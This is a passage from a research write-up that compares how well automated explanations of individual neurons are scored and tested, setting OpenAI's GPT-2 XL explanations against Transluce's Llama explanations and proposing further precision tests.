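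The two methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that explanations based on the top images are too specific and miss the neuron's weaker responses. This matches the low recall of GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL. The averages happen to be close to OpenAI's 0.15, but they come from whole images instead of tokens, and workers' mistakes probably lowered them.

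When a model replaced the workers, scores were higher overall, but Linear Explanations still came first on both image models. An automated score can therefore be a reasonable way to compare methods, at least when it covers the whole range of activations.

### Reasons to trust the scores

Transluce's human and automated explanations tended to score high on the same neurons, so the score seems to partly reflect how easy a neuron is to explain. But this agreement doesn't rule out low precision, because the annotator and the explainer worked from the same top excerpts and could both describe a neuron too broadly and still score well.

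Even if the scores are too high, they might still rank explanations correctly. Chen tested this on Neuronpedia's excerpts, in which the strongest activation usually falls on the middle token. Chen decided before the analysis that the ranking would count as harmed if the scores correlated more strongly with those of a rule that always picks the middle token than with scores on randomly cut text. The rank correlations were 0.51 with the rule's scores and 0.73 with the scores on randomly cut text, so the test did not show harm. Chen cautions that one simulator and 49 features are too few to rule it out.

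Choosing between explanations of the same feature is harder than ranking features. Chen scored 105 explanations of the 49 features on both sets of excerpts, and for 36 features the same explanation scored highest on both. The highest-scoring explanation differed between two halves of a single set about as often as it differed between the two sets, so the test was too small to show whether the cue changes which explanation is chosen. Transluce had more text per neuron, but it also had to choose among 25 candidate explanations.

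Explanations may also prove useful in practice. Choi and colleagues report that people using Transluce's interface found previously unknown *spurious correlations* in Llama, meaning irrelevant associations that contribute to its known mistakes. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) uses the same explanations to study how the model handles ethical questions. Even an imprecise explanation can help in this kind of work, because it gives researchers somewhere to look and they can check it against the excerpts.

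Errors in an explanation matter more for steering, because a user who turns down a neuron on the basis of its explanation also changes the model's behaviour on any other text that activates the neuron. Choi and colleagues found in pilot experiments that steering works better with explanations that also predict the related contexts in which a neuron is not relevant, and they call for a score based on precision.

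The interface also groups neurons with similar explanations and has a language model write a title for each group. These titles have no score, and *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* points out that nobody tests them against the neurons' activations. A user who relies on them could be misled even if every explanation in the group were accurate.

### Which tests Transluce's explanations have faced

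Researchers have tested OpenAI's explanations in more ways than Transluce's, partly because OpenAI's are older. In the table, "none known" means nobody seems to have published a result.

| Test | OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL | Transluce's explanations of Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation on top and random excerpts | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| Rescoring with a different simulator | 0.20 with Jev, on 400 neurons | 0.38 with a prompted Llama, on 100 neurons |
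| Correlation on random excerpts alone | Lower than 0.15 | None known |
| Precision and recall | 0.64 and 0.50, on 300 high-scoring neurons | None known |
| Effect of overwriting the neurons | Mostly no better than random neurons | Steering in practice, but no comparable test known |
| Same pipeline on a model with random parameters | None known | None known |

Huang and colleagues' precision test would be easy to repeat on Llama, since the model and Transluce's explanations are public. Testing 300 explanations with 20 sentences each would require 6,000 short runs of an 8-billion-parameter model. A researcher would have to test positive and negative activations separately, and should include neurons with average scores as well as those with the highest.

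Reweighting Transluce's existing excerpts would not be enough to estimate the correlation across the neuron's whole range of activations. The five random excerpts would have to represent the rest of a pool of about 667,000, so each would count about 133,000 times as much as one of the 20 top excerpts. The result would depend almost entirely on five passages that may not activate the neuron at all. A reliable estimate would need many more excerpts, including some that fit the explanation but don't activate the neuron.
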